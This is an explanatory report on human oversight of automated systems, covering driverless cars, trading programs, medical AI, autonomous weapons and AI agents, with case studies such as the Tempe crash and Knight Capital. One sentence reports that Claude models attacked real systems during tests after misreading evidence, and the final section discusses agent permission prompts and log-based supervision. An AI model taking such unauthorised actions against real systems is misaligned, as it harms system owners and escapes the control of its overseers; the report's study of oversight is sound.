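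This supports the view that setting the objective and its limits well matters more than having a person at every step. But it also suggests that the people who set them cannot always be relied on, since ministers and senior officials controlled Robodebt throughout and could have changed or ended it at any time. The tribunal's rulings show what individual review can add. Carney found the flaw in the rule by examining single cases, but someone with authority over the whole scheme then had to act on his findings.

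The EU's oversight rules might not have stopped the scheme. Article 14 of the AI Act would probably not apply to it. The European Commission's draft guidelines note that not every automated decision-making system is an AI system under the Act, and dividing a number by 26 involves none of the inference that the definition requires. Article 22 of the GDPR covers any automated processing of personal data, but it allows automation that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. Australian law did let officials use computers to make social security decisions, and it gave recipients a right of appeal. But it did not let officials make up people's fortnightly income, with or without a computer.

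## How much supervision do driving, trading and medical systems get?

Someone overseeing a car or a trading program may have less than a second to prevent harm, while a doctor checking a repeat prescription may have days. Regulators in all three fields let some systems act without a person watching each step. The safeguards they require instead vary, and the time available explains only part of the difference.

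### Levels of driving automation

In an automated car, the passenger chooses the destination and the developer decides how the car drives, within traffic law. SAE International, which publishes engineering standards, defines six levels of automation by how the system and the person divide the driving.

| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or brakes briefly in an emergency | Drives |
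| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest of the driving |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road throughout, ready to take over at once |
| 3 | Drives under certain conditions | May look away, but must take over when the system asks |
| 4 | Drives under certain conditions and can stop safely by itself | Doesn't need to watch or take over |
| 5 | Drives wherever a person could | Doesn't need to watch or take over |

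The conditions at levels 3 and 4 are limits set in advance. For example, a developer might restrict a car to mapped streets, speeds below 45 mph and weather without snow.

Level 2 requires continuous supervision, which demands vigilance that people find hard to sustain. At Level 3, the driver can look away but must later take back control, which creates the handover problem. Drivers who have been reading have to work out where the other cars are and what the danger is before they can steer safely. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 people in a driving simulator to take back control when there was no emergency. The drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds, and typically longer if they had been reading.

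UN Regulation No. 157, which covers level 3 motorway lane-keeping systems, gives the driver at least ten seconds to respond to a takeover request before the car begins to stop by itself. At 130 km/h, the maximum allowed speed, a car travels about 360 metres in that time. The system has to keep driving until the driver takes over, and has to brake or swerve by itself if a danger appears too suddenly for a handover. At level 3, the driver is therefore a safeguard only against problems that the system detects early enough to hand over control.

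### The Tempe crash

Uber's test car in Tempe, Arizona, also had an operator in the driver's seat who was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. On the night of 18 March 2018, the car was driving itself along a fixed route when it hit Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and video of the operator.

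| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg but classifies her as a vehicle | Is looking down towards her phone |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "unknown object" | Is still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, but doesn't expect it to cross | Is still looking down |
| 1.5 | Plans to steer around an unknown object | Is still looking down |
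| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and holds back the brakes for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and begins to slow gently | Has not yet taken control |
| 0.02 | Is travelling at 39 mph | Starts to steer |

Each time the software changed its classification, it discarded Herzberg's earlier positions, so it never detected that she was crossing the road. Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. If the car could no longer avoid a crash after that second, it would not brake hard to reduce the impact. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking while Uber's system was driving. The company relied on the operator to fill these gaps, but the car did not warn her when the delay began.

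The board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. A rough calculation supports this. Police found that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, so it needed about 21 metres to stop from 44 mph. A driver who took 1.5 seconds to react would travel another 30 metres before braking. To stop in time, the driver would have needed to notice the danger about 2.6 seconds before the car reached Herzberg. The car had detected her about 5.6 seconds before it reached her.

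According to her phone records, the operator was streaming a television show. The board named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and called her prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. It also blamed Uber for not preparing for that effect. The company had cut the crew from two operators to one and rarely checked the recordings from inside its cars. After the crash, it brought back the second operator, began monitoring operators' attention in real time, and let the car brake hard to soften an impact.

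Prosecutors charged the operator but not Uber. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She shared responsibility for the crash, because she had the knowledge and the controls to prevent it and chose to watch something else. But Uber had made one operator's attention the only protection against the faults it expected in its unfinished software.

### Taxis with nobody in the driver's seat

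Waymo runs level 4 taxis without an operator on board. When a car meets something confusing, such as a blocked street, it can send a question to remote staff, who can answer it or suggest a path. The car still controls its own steering and brakes. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that it had about 70 remote staff on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. That is more than 40 cars per person, too many for the staff to watch them all.

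Remote staff could not act quickly enough to prevent a sudden crash, so the car has to respond on its own. In January 2026, a Waymo taxi hit a student in Santa Monica, California, who reported minor injuries. Waymo says the child ran out from behind a parked vehicle and the taxi braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before impact. The NTSB opened an investigation into the cause.

Removing the driver also removes someone who can recognise an unusual situation after a collision. In October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but still hit her. It then pulled over, as Cruise had designed it to do after a collision, and dragged her about 20 feet. A driver would probably have realised she was under the car. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General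 Motors later stopped funding the service.

Waymo compared crashes over 96 million driverless miles, up to June 2025, with the number estimated for human drivers over the same distance in the same cities. It reported 91% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death and 80% fewer that caused any injury. The company made the comparison itself, but it used crashes that US regulators require it to report. The distance is too short for a useful comparison of deaths alone, because at the US rate of about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused only about one.

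The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires every vehicle to have a driver who controls it at all times. An amendment in force since 2022 treats an automated system as meeting that requirement if it complies with the relevant technical rules and national law.

Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires a "technical supervisor", a person who can switch off the vehicle remotely or approve a manoeuvre it proposes when it gets stuck. The supervisor doesn't have to watch the vehicle throughout the trip. This arrangement is close to what Baum and Laux call a switch, although the supervisor's intervention would come too late in a sudden crash.

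Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which the government plans to bring fully into force in 2027, makes a company answerable for how an authorised car drives itself. While the system is driving, the person in the driving seat is not guilty of offences such as speeding. Since July 2026, police in California have been able to issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule.

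A UN working party endorsed a draft regulation on automated driving in January 2026. The draft would require manufacturers to provide a safety case, meaning a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe, and to monitor the cars once they are on the road. The rules would rely on this evidence instead of supervision by a driver.

### Limits on trading programs

In automated trading, the firm sets the objective, such as buying 100,000 shares by the end of the day without pushing up the price. The program chooses when to buy and how many shares to buy at a time. Traders and risk staff watch the firm's positions, but a fast program can send thousands of orders before anyone has read the first alert. Many of these programs use no machine learning, but the rules apply either way.

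EU Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires a trading firm's software to check every order, before it goes out, against limits on price, value, volume and the number of messages sent to the exchange. If a fault turns an order for 10,000 shares into one for 10 million, the volume limit should block it. No person has to approve each order, but after a set number of repeated trades the software must disable the strategy until a designated member of staff switches it back on.

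Firms must also be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders immediately, on every exchange. Traders and independent risk staff must monitor trading in real time and receive alerts within five seconds. A program sending 1,000 orders a second could send 5,000 before an alert arrives, so staff can only catch problems that the limits failed to prevent.

In the US, the Securities and Exchange Commission's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, requires brokers to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or that look like mistakes. It does not explicitly require them to be able to cancel all orders at once. FINRA, which regulates US brokers, advises firms to be able to disable a faulty algorithm quickly, and exchanges offer controls that cancel a firm's open orders.

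### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The US rule was already in force on 1 August 2012, when the broker Knight Capital lost more than 460 million dollars in about 45 minutes. The SEC described what happened in its 2013 order against the firm.

Knight's new order-routing code reused a setting that had once activated Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using years before but never deleted. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When the market opened, the setting activated Power Peg on that server. Power Peg divided each customer's order into smaller ones and was supposed to stop once it had bought or sold enough shares. But Knight had moved the part of the program that kept count, so Power Peg kept trading. It made about 4 million trades covering 397 million shares in response to 212 customer orders.

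The limits failed because Knight had not connected them to the orders. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit but ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had bought and $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning them. The positions grew by an average of nearly $2.5 million a second, so a working limit would have stopped the trading about one second after it began.

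Monitoring failed as well. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg and an error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. The tool that displayed the firm's positions relied on people to notice a problem. When staff did notice, they tried to repair the software while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

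Knight lost about 10 million dollars a minute on average. If someone had shut off the software after five minutes, the loss would have been around 50 million dollars. That person would not have needed to understand the fault, which is the advantage of what Manheim calls a circuit breaker. Knight's staff were present and trying to help, but they had no prepared way to stop the trading and looked for the cause first.

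Knight could not undo most of the trades because other investors had bought and sold in good faith, and the exchanges cancelled trades in only six stocks. Knight needed a $400 million rescue from investors within days, and the SEC later fined it $12 million for breaking the market access rule. The rule already required the right kind of limit, but nobody had discovered before the crash that Knight's limit did not work.

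### An eye test that no clinician reads

One of the first AI systems to work without human review was medical, even though doctors usually have more time than drivers or traders. In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, which checks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software analyses the photographs without a clinician having to read them. If it detects more than mild disease, it refers the patient to an eye specialist. Otherwise, it recommends repeating the test in 12 months.

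The developer tested the system on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites and compared its results with those of expert readers. The system identified 87.2% of patients who had the disease it was testing for (its sensitivity) and cleared 90.7% of those who did not (its specificity). The researchers had set minimums of 85% and 82.5% in advance.

If 100 out of 1,000 patients have the disease, a system this accurate finds 87 of them, misses 13, and refers about 84 people who don't have it. Kandikatla and Radeljić recommend that a physician review the findings of such systems to avoid false positives. But a specialist will see those 84 anyway. Missing the 13 patients is more serious, and to find them someone would have to read the photographs of all 829 people the system cleared. Few primary care doctors can do that, so the clinic would need the specialists whose shortage was the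 reason for using the system.

Restrictions on who can be tested and repeat testing take the place of a human reviewer. The authorisation excludes people with symptoms such as persistent vision loss, who need a specialist whatever the software finds. The disease usually develops slowly, so the next annual test may catch a missed case if the patient comes back. The American Medical Association's policy is that developers of autonomous diagnostic systems should accept liability for misdiagnosis and carry insurance for it.

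### One radiologist or two?

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each breast-screening mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could identify which mammograms would benefit from a second reading. For half of the participants, two radiologists read every mammogram as usual. For the other half, software scored the cancer risk of each mammogram from 1 to 10. Mammograms that scored 10 went to two radiologists and the rest went to one. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists to examine.

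Ya Libnan's *AI helped doctors find 29% more breast cancers* (2026) reports this increase among more than 105,000 women, with 44% fewer readings for radiologists to do. But finding more cancers does not prove that screening works better, because some tumours would never have caused harm. A more informative measure is how many women are diagnosed with cancer between screenings, after a seemingly clear mammogram.

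The trial's latest results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, provide that measure. There were 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the result met the trial's test for showing that AI-supported screening was no worse. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. *AI di Skrining Mamografi* (2026), an Indonesian explainer on the trial by Bhyllabus l'énigme, also reports higher sensitivity and less reading work.

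At least one radiologist still read every image in MASAI, so the trial supports replacing the second reader of low-risk images but did not directly test replacing the first. It is good evidence for using AI to decide where human attention should go. England is now testing AI in screening on a larger scale. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that the three-year trial will involve nearly 700,000 women.

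### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is testing whether an AI system can renew prescriptions and, eventually, do so without a doctor's approval. The patient requests a medicine that a doctor has already prescribed, answers some questions and pays $4, and the system decides whether to renew it. Doctronic built the system and runs the service under an agreement with the state that sets the limits. The system covers about 190 medicines and may renew them for up to 90 days, but it may not prescribe controlled drugs or change a treatment.

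The agreement reduces human review in stages. According to Healthesystems, a physician checks the first 250 patients' renewals before they reach the pharmacy, checks the next 1,000 afterwards, and then reviews 5–10% of cases each month. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) says the 250 and 1,000 thresholds apply separately to each group of medicines.

The programme has moved more slowly than the company hoped. Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, reported in July that Doctronic expected to switch to fully automated renewals soon. But seven months after the launch, Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* found the programme still in its first phase, with doctors checking the AI's work. Nonalgorithmic cites figures showing that the AI completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 requests the service received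 from January to September. In October, Utah authorised an AI system to issue first-time prescriptions for acne, though KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) notes that doctors must review every case.

In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. When that physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. The 97% figure is inflated because the second physician saw only cases that the first had questioned, so the extra review could only raise the rate of agreement. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians. The state has since begun a separate review with ten volunteer clinicians.

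Two doctors can also agree with the AI because all three lack the same information. Nonalgorithmic cites an article in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that found no evidence in public documents that the system can see laboratory results or physicians' notes. Some of the medicines, such as levothyroxine for thyroid disease, require blood tests to be used safely. Alan Smith, who chairs the state's medical licensing board, says patients' conditions have often changed when he sees them after six months. A doctor who checks only the answers the AI collected would miss such a change too.

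The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only after the state had signed it, and in April it called for the programme's suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a physician was reviewing every refill. That is a fair defence of the first phase, but not of the later ones. If the AI renewed 1,000 prescriptions in a month and two were dangerous, a reviewer who checked a random 10% would have a 19% chance of seeing at least one of them.

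Cost explains why a company would want to stop reviewing every case. Suppose a doctor's check costs 5 dollars and catches 80% of inappropriate renewals, and 3% of the AI's recommendations are inappropriate. Catching one inappropriate renewal then costs about 208 dollars (5 ÷ (0.03 × 0.8)), so checking is worthwhile if such a renewal does more lasting harm than that on average. One hospital stay per 100 inappropriate renewals could be enough to raise the average above 208 dollars. But the company earns only 4 dollars from each renewal, so it would lose money on every check while patients received most of the benefit.

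Liability could correct this if the company had to pay for the harm. Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) leaves patients' legal remedies intact, and Doctronic carries malpractice insurance. However, Nonalgorithmic reports that the company's terms of service cap damages and require patients to arbitrate individually. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, health law scholar Michelle Mello says the courts have not yet worked out who is liable. She also considers most of the medicines low-risk.

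The agreement lasts 12 months from January 2026, and Utah can end it at any time, so the state is in command of the programme. It will soon have to decide whether the evidence justifies continuing.

### Why the fields differ

| System | Time to prevent harm | What tests can show | Can people undo an error? | Who bears the loss or liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxi | A second or less in a sudden crash | Injury rates, but little yet about deaths | Not an injury or a death | The company, in part and depending on the country |
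| Trading program | Fractions of a second per order | Whether limits block bad orders | Rarely | The trading firm |
| Eye screening | Months | Accuracy against expert readers | Often, if the patient is tested again in time | The developer, under the medical association's policy |
| Mammography | Days or weeks | Cancers found and missed | Only if a later diagnosis comes early enough | The screening service and its radiologists |
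| Prescription renewal | Hours to weeks | Agreement with doctors, and eventually patients' health | Often, if someone notices in time | Unsettled |

Live supervision can work only if a person can react in time. Nobody can approve each movement of a steering wheel or each of 1,000 orders a second, so people must set limits and run tests beforehand. Reaction time does not explain the medical cases, where a doctor could review every result but regulators sometimes allow the system to act alone.

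Testability explains more of the difference among medical systems. The eye test covers one narrow question, and researchers could compare its results with experts' answers. Whether to renew a prescription depends on facts about the patient that both the AI and its reviewer may lack, so their agreement is weaker evidence that the decision is right. For mammography, the evidence supports removing one reader from most cases, and the Swedish trial removed no more than that.

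Being able to reverse an error matters most when testing leaves doubt about a system. A doctor who reviews a renewal two days later can still stop a 90-day course of tablets, so checking afterwards may be enough for many medicines, but not for a drug that could cause serious harm with the first dose. People can rarely undo an error in driving or trading, so the limits on those systems have to work the first time, which Knight's limits failed to do.

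Liability affects who pays for safeguards, but it does not by itself make a system safer. Knight had strong financial reasons to connect its limits and still failed to, which is why regulators also require the controls directly. In Utah, the incentive is weaker because nobody yet knows who would pay for a harmful renewal. Doctors there also have time to check renewals, so the state could keep requiring their approval until it has settled who is liable and seen how patients' health is affected.

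## What human judgement do weapons require?

A person who launches a weapon that picks its own targets can decide in advance what kind of target it may strike, in what area and for how long. Within those limits, the weapon's sensors and software determine what it hits and when. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, counts mines as very simple weapons of this kind, because a mine strikes whatever triggers it.

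Two more advanced weapons show how much the limits can vary. One is a gun that defends a warship against incoming missiles. The other is a loitering munition, an armed drone that circles an area until it detects something that matches a target profile, such as a radar signal, then dives onto it. Some loitering munitions wait for an operator's approval, but the one in the table does not.

| | Ship's defensive gun | Loitering munition |
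|---|---|---|
| Target type, set in advance | Fast objects heading for the ship | Objects that match a profile, such as enemy radars |
| Area | A few kilometres around the ship | Possibly hundreds of square kilometres |
| Time for a person to consider a target | Seconds | Often minutes |
| Left to the machine | Which object to fire at, and when | Which object to attack, where and when |
| What a person can still do | Switch the gun off | Call off the attack, if the radio link works |

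The gun's crew cannot approve every shot. If ten missiles flying at 300 metres per second appear 15 kilometres away, the crew has 50 seconds before they arrive. At ten seconds per approval, the crew could approve only five. But they can decide beforehand when to put the gun in automatic mode, and they can stop it if a friendly aircraft approaches.

For the loitering munition, the area and duration of the search matter more. Suppose that in every 100 square kilometres, one civilian vehicle an hour looks enough like the target to trigger an attack. A munition that searched 200 square kilometres for three hours would encounter about six such vehicles. If it searched five square kilometres for 12 minutes, the chance of encountering one would be about 1%.

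Most current practice is closer to the first case. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), armed forces typically use autonomous weapons only against targets such as missiles, radars and warships, and mostly where there are no civilians. Operators supervise almost all of these weapons in real time and can intervene. But the ICRC warns that armed forces are widening the range of targets and situations, partly by developing loitering munitions.

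### The US standard

The main US policy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designers to build weapons that let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

This does not require a person to approve each strike. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, and it sets out how the department can approve such weapons. The commander can exercise judgement by choosing where and when to use the weapon. The weapon must finish its attack within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or request input from the operator. Baum and Laux would call such limits anticipatory oversight.

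The directive treats a weapon as semi-autonomous if it engages only targets that an operator has selected. An operator can select a group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a whole class, such as every tank of a certain model. A loitering munition that attacks any radar of a given type is therefore autonomous, even though a person chose the type.

Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the weapons enter service. The directive exempts some supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided they target equipment rather than people. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for an urgent military need. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons that target people.

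Critics object that the central phrase, "appropriate levels", is vague. The Arms Control Association points out that neither the original 2012 directive nor the 2023 revision explained it. Some flexibility makes sense, since the gun and the loitering munition need different kinds of judgement. But an outsider cannot use the phrase alone to show that a particular weapon has too little human control. The think tank CNAS (2023) calls the wording a centrepiece of the US position at the United Nations, so changing it would matter beyond the Pentagon.

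The definitions were still due for revision in July 2026, when *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argued for updating them. Meanwhile, the department is expanding its use of these weapons. On 2 December, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that officials had set deadlines for a new command that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed two months earlier.

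### The Patriot shootdowns

Two accidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq show that a person can be in charge of a weapon and still have little control over it. Both involved Patriot, a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles.

On 23 March, a Patriot battery in Kuwait detected a British Tornado jet returning from a mission. The software classified it as a missile that homes in on radars. The aircraft did not answer the battery's electronic request to identify itself as friendly. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.

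The crew could have held fire, so the decision was formally theirs. But Britain's Ministry of Defence found that the software's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad, and that the battery lacked the communications link that would have given it more information about the surrounding airspace. The crew's training had also focused on recognising threats rather than false alarms. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

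On 2 April, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), a false track on the unit's screens looked like a ballistic missile. An officer ordered the launchers to be made ready, intending only to prepare. But the system was in automatic mode, so the officer had in effect approved an attack without knowing it, and the system fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

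The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software, which encourages automation bias. It also noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions while some 60 Patriot units were in the field. The units therefore had millions of chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat, so even a very low error rate could lead to deaths. Of the 11 targets they engaged, nine were enemy missiles and two were friendly aircraft, which they shot down.

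A rule requiring human approval would not have saved the Tornado, because the Patriot crew approved the launch. Narrower criteria, a working link to other units and practice with false alarms would have given the crew a better chance of avoiding the mistake. The directive's exemption for defensive systems probably covers weapons much like Patriot, so one could enter service without the senior review. Limiting such weapons to equipment targets does not remove the danger to people, since aircraft have people inside.

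### What the Red Cross proposes

The ICRC starts from the fact that the user of an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what, when or where it will strike. Before activating the weapon, commanders must therefore judge whether every strike it could make, anywhere in the area and at any time while it is active, would be lawful. They can do this only if strict limits keep the number of possible outcomes small.

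It recommends that a treaty ban two kinds of autonomous weapon outright. One is any weapon whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, including those that keep learning after activation in ways the user cannot foresee. The other is any weapon that targets people directly. For all other autonomous weapons, it proposes:

- limiting targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships,
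- limiting how long, how widely and on what scale the weapon operates,
- using it only where there are no civilians or civilian objects,
- requiring effective human supervision, with the ability to intervene and deactivate the weapon in time.

The limit on targets addresses the risk that a target's legal status can change between activation and strike. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that briefly carries soldiers. The bus may be a lawful target at noon and protected an hour later, while a warship remains a military object throughout.

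The ICRC (2026) says it does not aim to ban all autonomous weapons. The ship's gun could meet its conditions if a sailor could switch it off in time. A loitering munition that hunted radars in an empty desert might also meet them, but only if the operator kept a link to it. The US directive does not require this of every autonomous weapon. It also leaves the department to judge which time limits and targets are acceptable, whereas the ICRC would set some of the boundaries by treaty.

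### The UN talks

States discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 parties and decides by consensus. A group of government experts met in March 2026 and again from 31 August to 4 September to prepare elements of a possible agreement.

The draft they considered at the second meeting would prohibit the use of lethal autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the laws of war require. It also calls for human judgement and control, realistic testing, and predictable target selection. But it has no ban on targeting people, and it drops the limit in earlier versions that restricted targets to objects that are military by nature. The ICRC wanted both the ban and the limit in any final treaty, but considered the draft good enough to start negotiations.

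States mainly disagree over whether existing law is sufficient. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), Russia argues that it is, and the US prefers voluntary rules. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding agreement. In 2022, China proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but defined them so narrowly that the ban would not cover a weapon someone could still stop.

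By August 2026, 130 countries had expressed support for a binding agreement, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026), and more than 70 were ready to negotiate from the draft. But the CCW decides by consensus, and a few states objected, so its review conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Instead, the experts will draft an agreement in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether to make it binding.

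The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, defended the compromise as a significant step forward. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear negotiating mandate. The compromise commits states to drafting a text, but for at least two more years each country will mostly decide for itself what human control means.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Early in 2026, Anthropic and the US defence department disagreed over who should make that decision for AI models. The department was already using Claude on classified networks and wanted permission to use it for all lawful purposes. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

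Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote on 26 February that current AI models were not reliable enough to power weapons that select and attack targets with no human in the loop. But he said such weapons might be critical to national defence, and that the company had offered to work with the department on making them more reliable. Sean Parnell, a spokesman for the department, said it did not want to use AI for weapons that operate without human involvement, but would not let any company dictate how it makes operational decisions.

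Both sides therefore said they did not want Claude in such a weapon at the time. The department reasonably argues that an elected government, not a supplier, should set military rules. But its own directive allows approved weapons to choose their targets, so "all lawful purposes" could include a fully autonomous weapon, and the department can rewrite the directive. OpenAI made its own agreement with the department at about the same time. Its published terms bar its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The directive does not require approval of each strike, so that restriction is narrower than it seems.

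Later in the year, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had attacked real systems during tests after misreading evidence that the systems were real. This supported Amodei's point about reliability, and a similar mistake by a weapon could kill people.

On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued. On 26 March, federal judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked both measures, finding that the government had probably retaliated against the company for its public statements. On 8 April, a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation made under a different law. Both rulings were provisional and concerned how the government may treat a supplier, not how much human judgement a weapon needs.

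### Speed, law, accountability and dignity

The argument from speed is convincing for the ship's gun, because a crew that insisted on approving every shot could lose the ship. It is much weaker for a loitering munition, which can often keep circling while an operator looks at the target. The enemy may jam the radio link, which is a real military disadvantage of requiring approval, but the designer could make the munition abandon its attack when it loses contact. A designer who lets it continue is choosing to accept more risk to bystanders for a better chance of hitting the target.

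The laws of war require attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid excessive civilian harm and take precautions. Some researchers, such as the roboticist Ronald Arkin, have argued that machines might eventually follow these rules better than soldiers, because machines don't act out of fear or revenge. This could be true of recognising a tank, but the rules also protect soldiers who are wounded or surrendering, and a person's status can change in seconds. A commander who activates a weapon cannot know who will have surrendered an hour later. More accurate targeting would not solve this unless the weapon could also reliably recognise surrender, so the case for barring autonomous weapons from targeting people is much stronger than the case for barring them from targeting missiles.

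Someone must also answer for unlawful deaths. The ICRC says commanders remain accountable for the attacks they launch. But if a weapon hits an ambulance for reasons nobody could have foreseen, a court may struggle to show that the commander intended or knowingly risked it. A ban on unpredictable weapons would reduce this problem, because commanders could use only weapons whose effects they could foresee. Requiring a person to approve every strike would not solve it if that person, like the first Patriot crew, relied on a misleading screen.

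The Holy See argues from dignity that a machine should never decide who dies, however well it performs. One reply is that death by artillery shell is no more dignified. But the person who fires the shell has chosen what to attack, while the user of an autonomous weapon may not know that a particular target exists. The argument supports a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, but has little force against a gun that shoots down missiles.

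If dignity requires a human decision, a cursory approval may not be enough. In 2024, +972 Magazine reported that Israeli officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds reviewing each person whom an AI system, Lavender, had marked as a target. The Israeli military disputed the account and said that analysts examine targets independently. Under the ICRC's definition, such a system is a decision aid, not an autonomous weapon, so the ICRC's proposed limits on autonomous weapons would not apply to it.

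## How are AI agents supervised when they take thousands of actions?

Hasty approval is also a problem in ordinary offices, where an AI agent may ask its user for permission hundreds of times a day. An agent that pays suppliers might open files, compare figures, update records and send money, taking 2,000 actions to process a day's 300 invoices. If a person needs 30 seconds to judge each action, approving all of them would take nearly 17 hours, approving only the 300 payments would take two and a half hours, and approving only the dozen payments above 5,000 euros would take six minutes.

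### From approving every action to reading a log

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* ranks supervision arrangements by the user's role, and IMDA adapts the ranking into four levels of human involvement. The two scales match only roughly.

| User's role in the essay | What the user does | Closest level in Singapore's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request | A person approves every action |
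| Collaborator | Shares the work with the agent and can take over at any time | A person approves significant steps, such as any payment |
| Consultant | Comments on the agent's plans and can pause it | No separate level |
| Approver | Deals with obstacles and signs off consequential actions | A person approves only critical steps, such as payments above a set amount |
| Observer | Reads the log and can only shut the agent down | Nobody approves anything, but someone may audit the actions later |

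The name "approver" can be misleading because this user never sees most of the agent's actions. According to the essay, an agent may also not reliably recognise which actions are serious enough to need approval. A fixed rule, such as requiring approval for payments over 5,000 euros, doesn't rely on the agent's judgement, but it will miss a small payment to a fraudster.

An observer can find a wrong payment in the log the next morning, but the off-switch helps only if somebody is reading the log when the agent makes a mistake. The essay suggests that agents supervised this way may be justifiable where human involvement would make the result worse, or where they work in a closed environment, unable to affect the outside world. The 2026 incidents showed that developers can be mistaken about whether an environment is closed.

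The essay proposes that an outside body certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may run. To find an agent's level, testers would first let it work alone, then give it more help until it completed enough of the test tasks. The test would measure how much help an agent needs to succeed, but not how much harm its failures do. If the pass mark were 95%, an agent that handled 96 of 100 test payments correctly would count as able to work alone, even if it sent the other four to fraudsters.

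Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, object to placing agents on a single scale of autonomy. They think risk depends more on what an agent is allowed to change, how long its tasks and permissions last, and how directly it affects the world. For example, a payment agent that loses its bank access after each run is safer than one that keeps it all weekend, even if nobody approves either agent's actions.

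### What experienced users do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides the best evidence on how people supervise agents. It examines how customers used the company's models in late 2025 and early 2026. Much of the study concerns Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which by default asks for permission before it runs commands or changes files. Users can turn these requests off and let the agent act without asking.

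People with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of their sessions, and people with around 750 sessions did it in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it.

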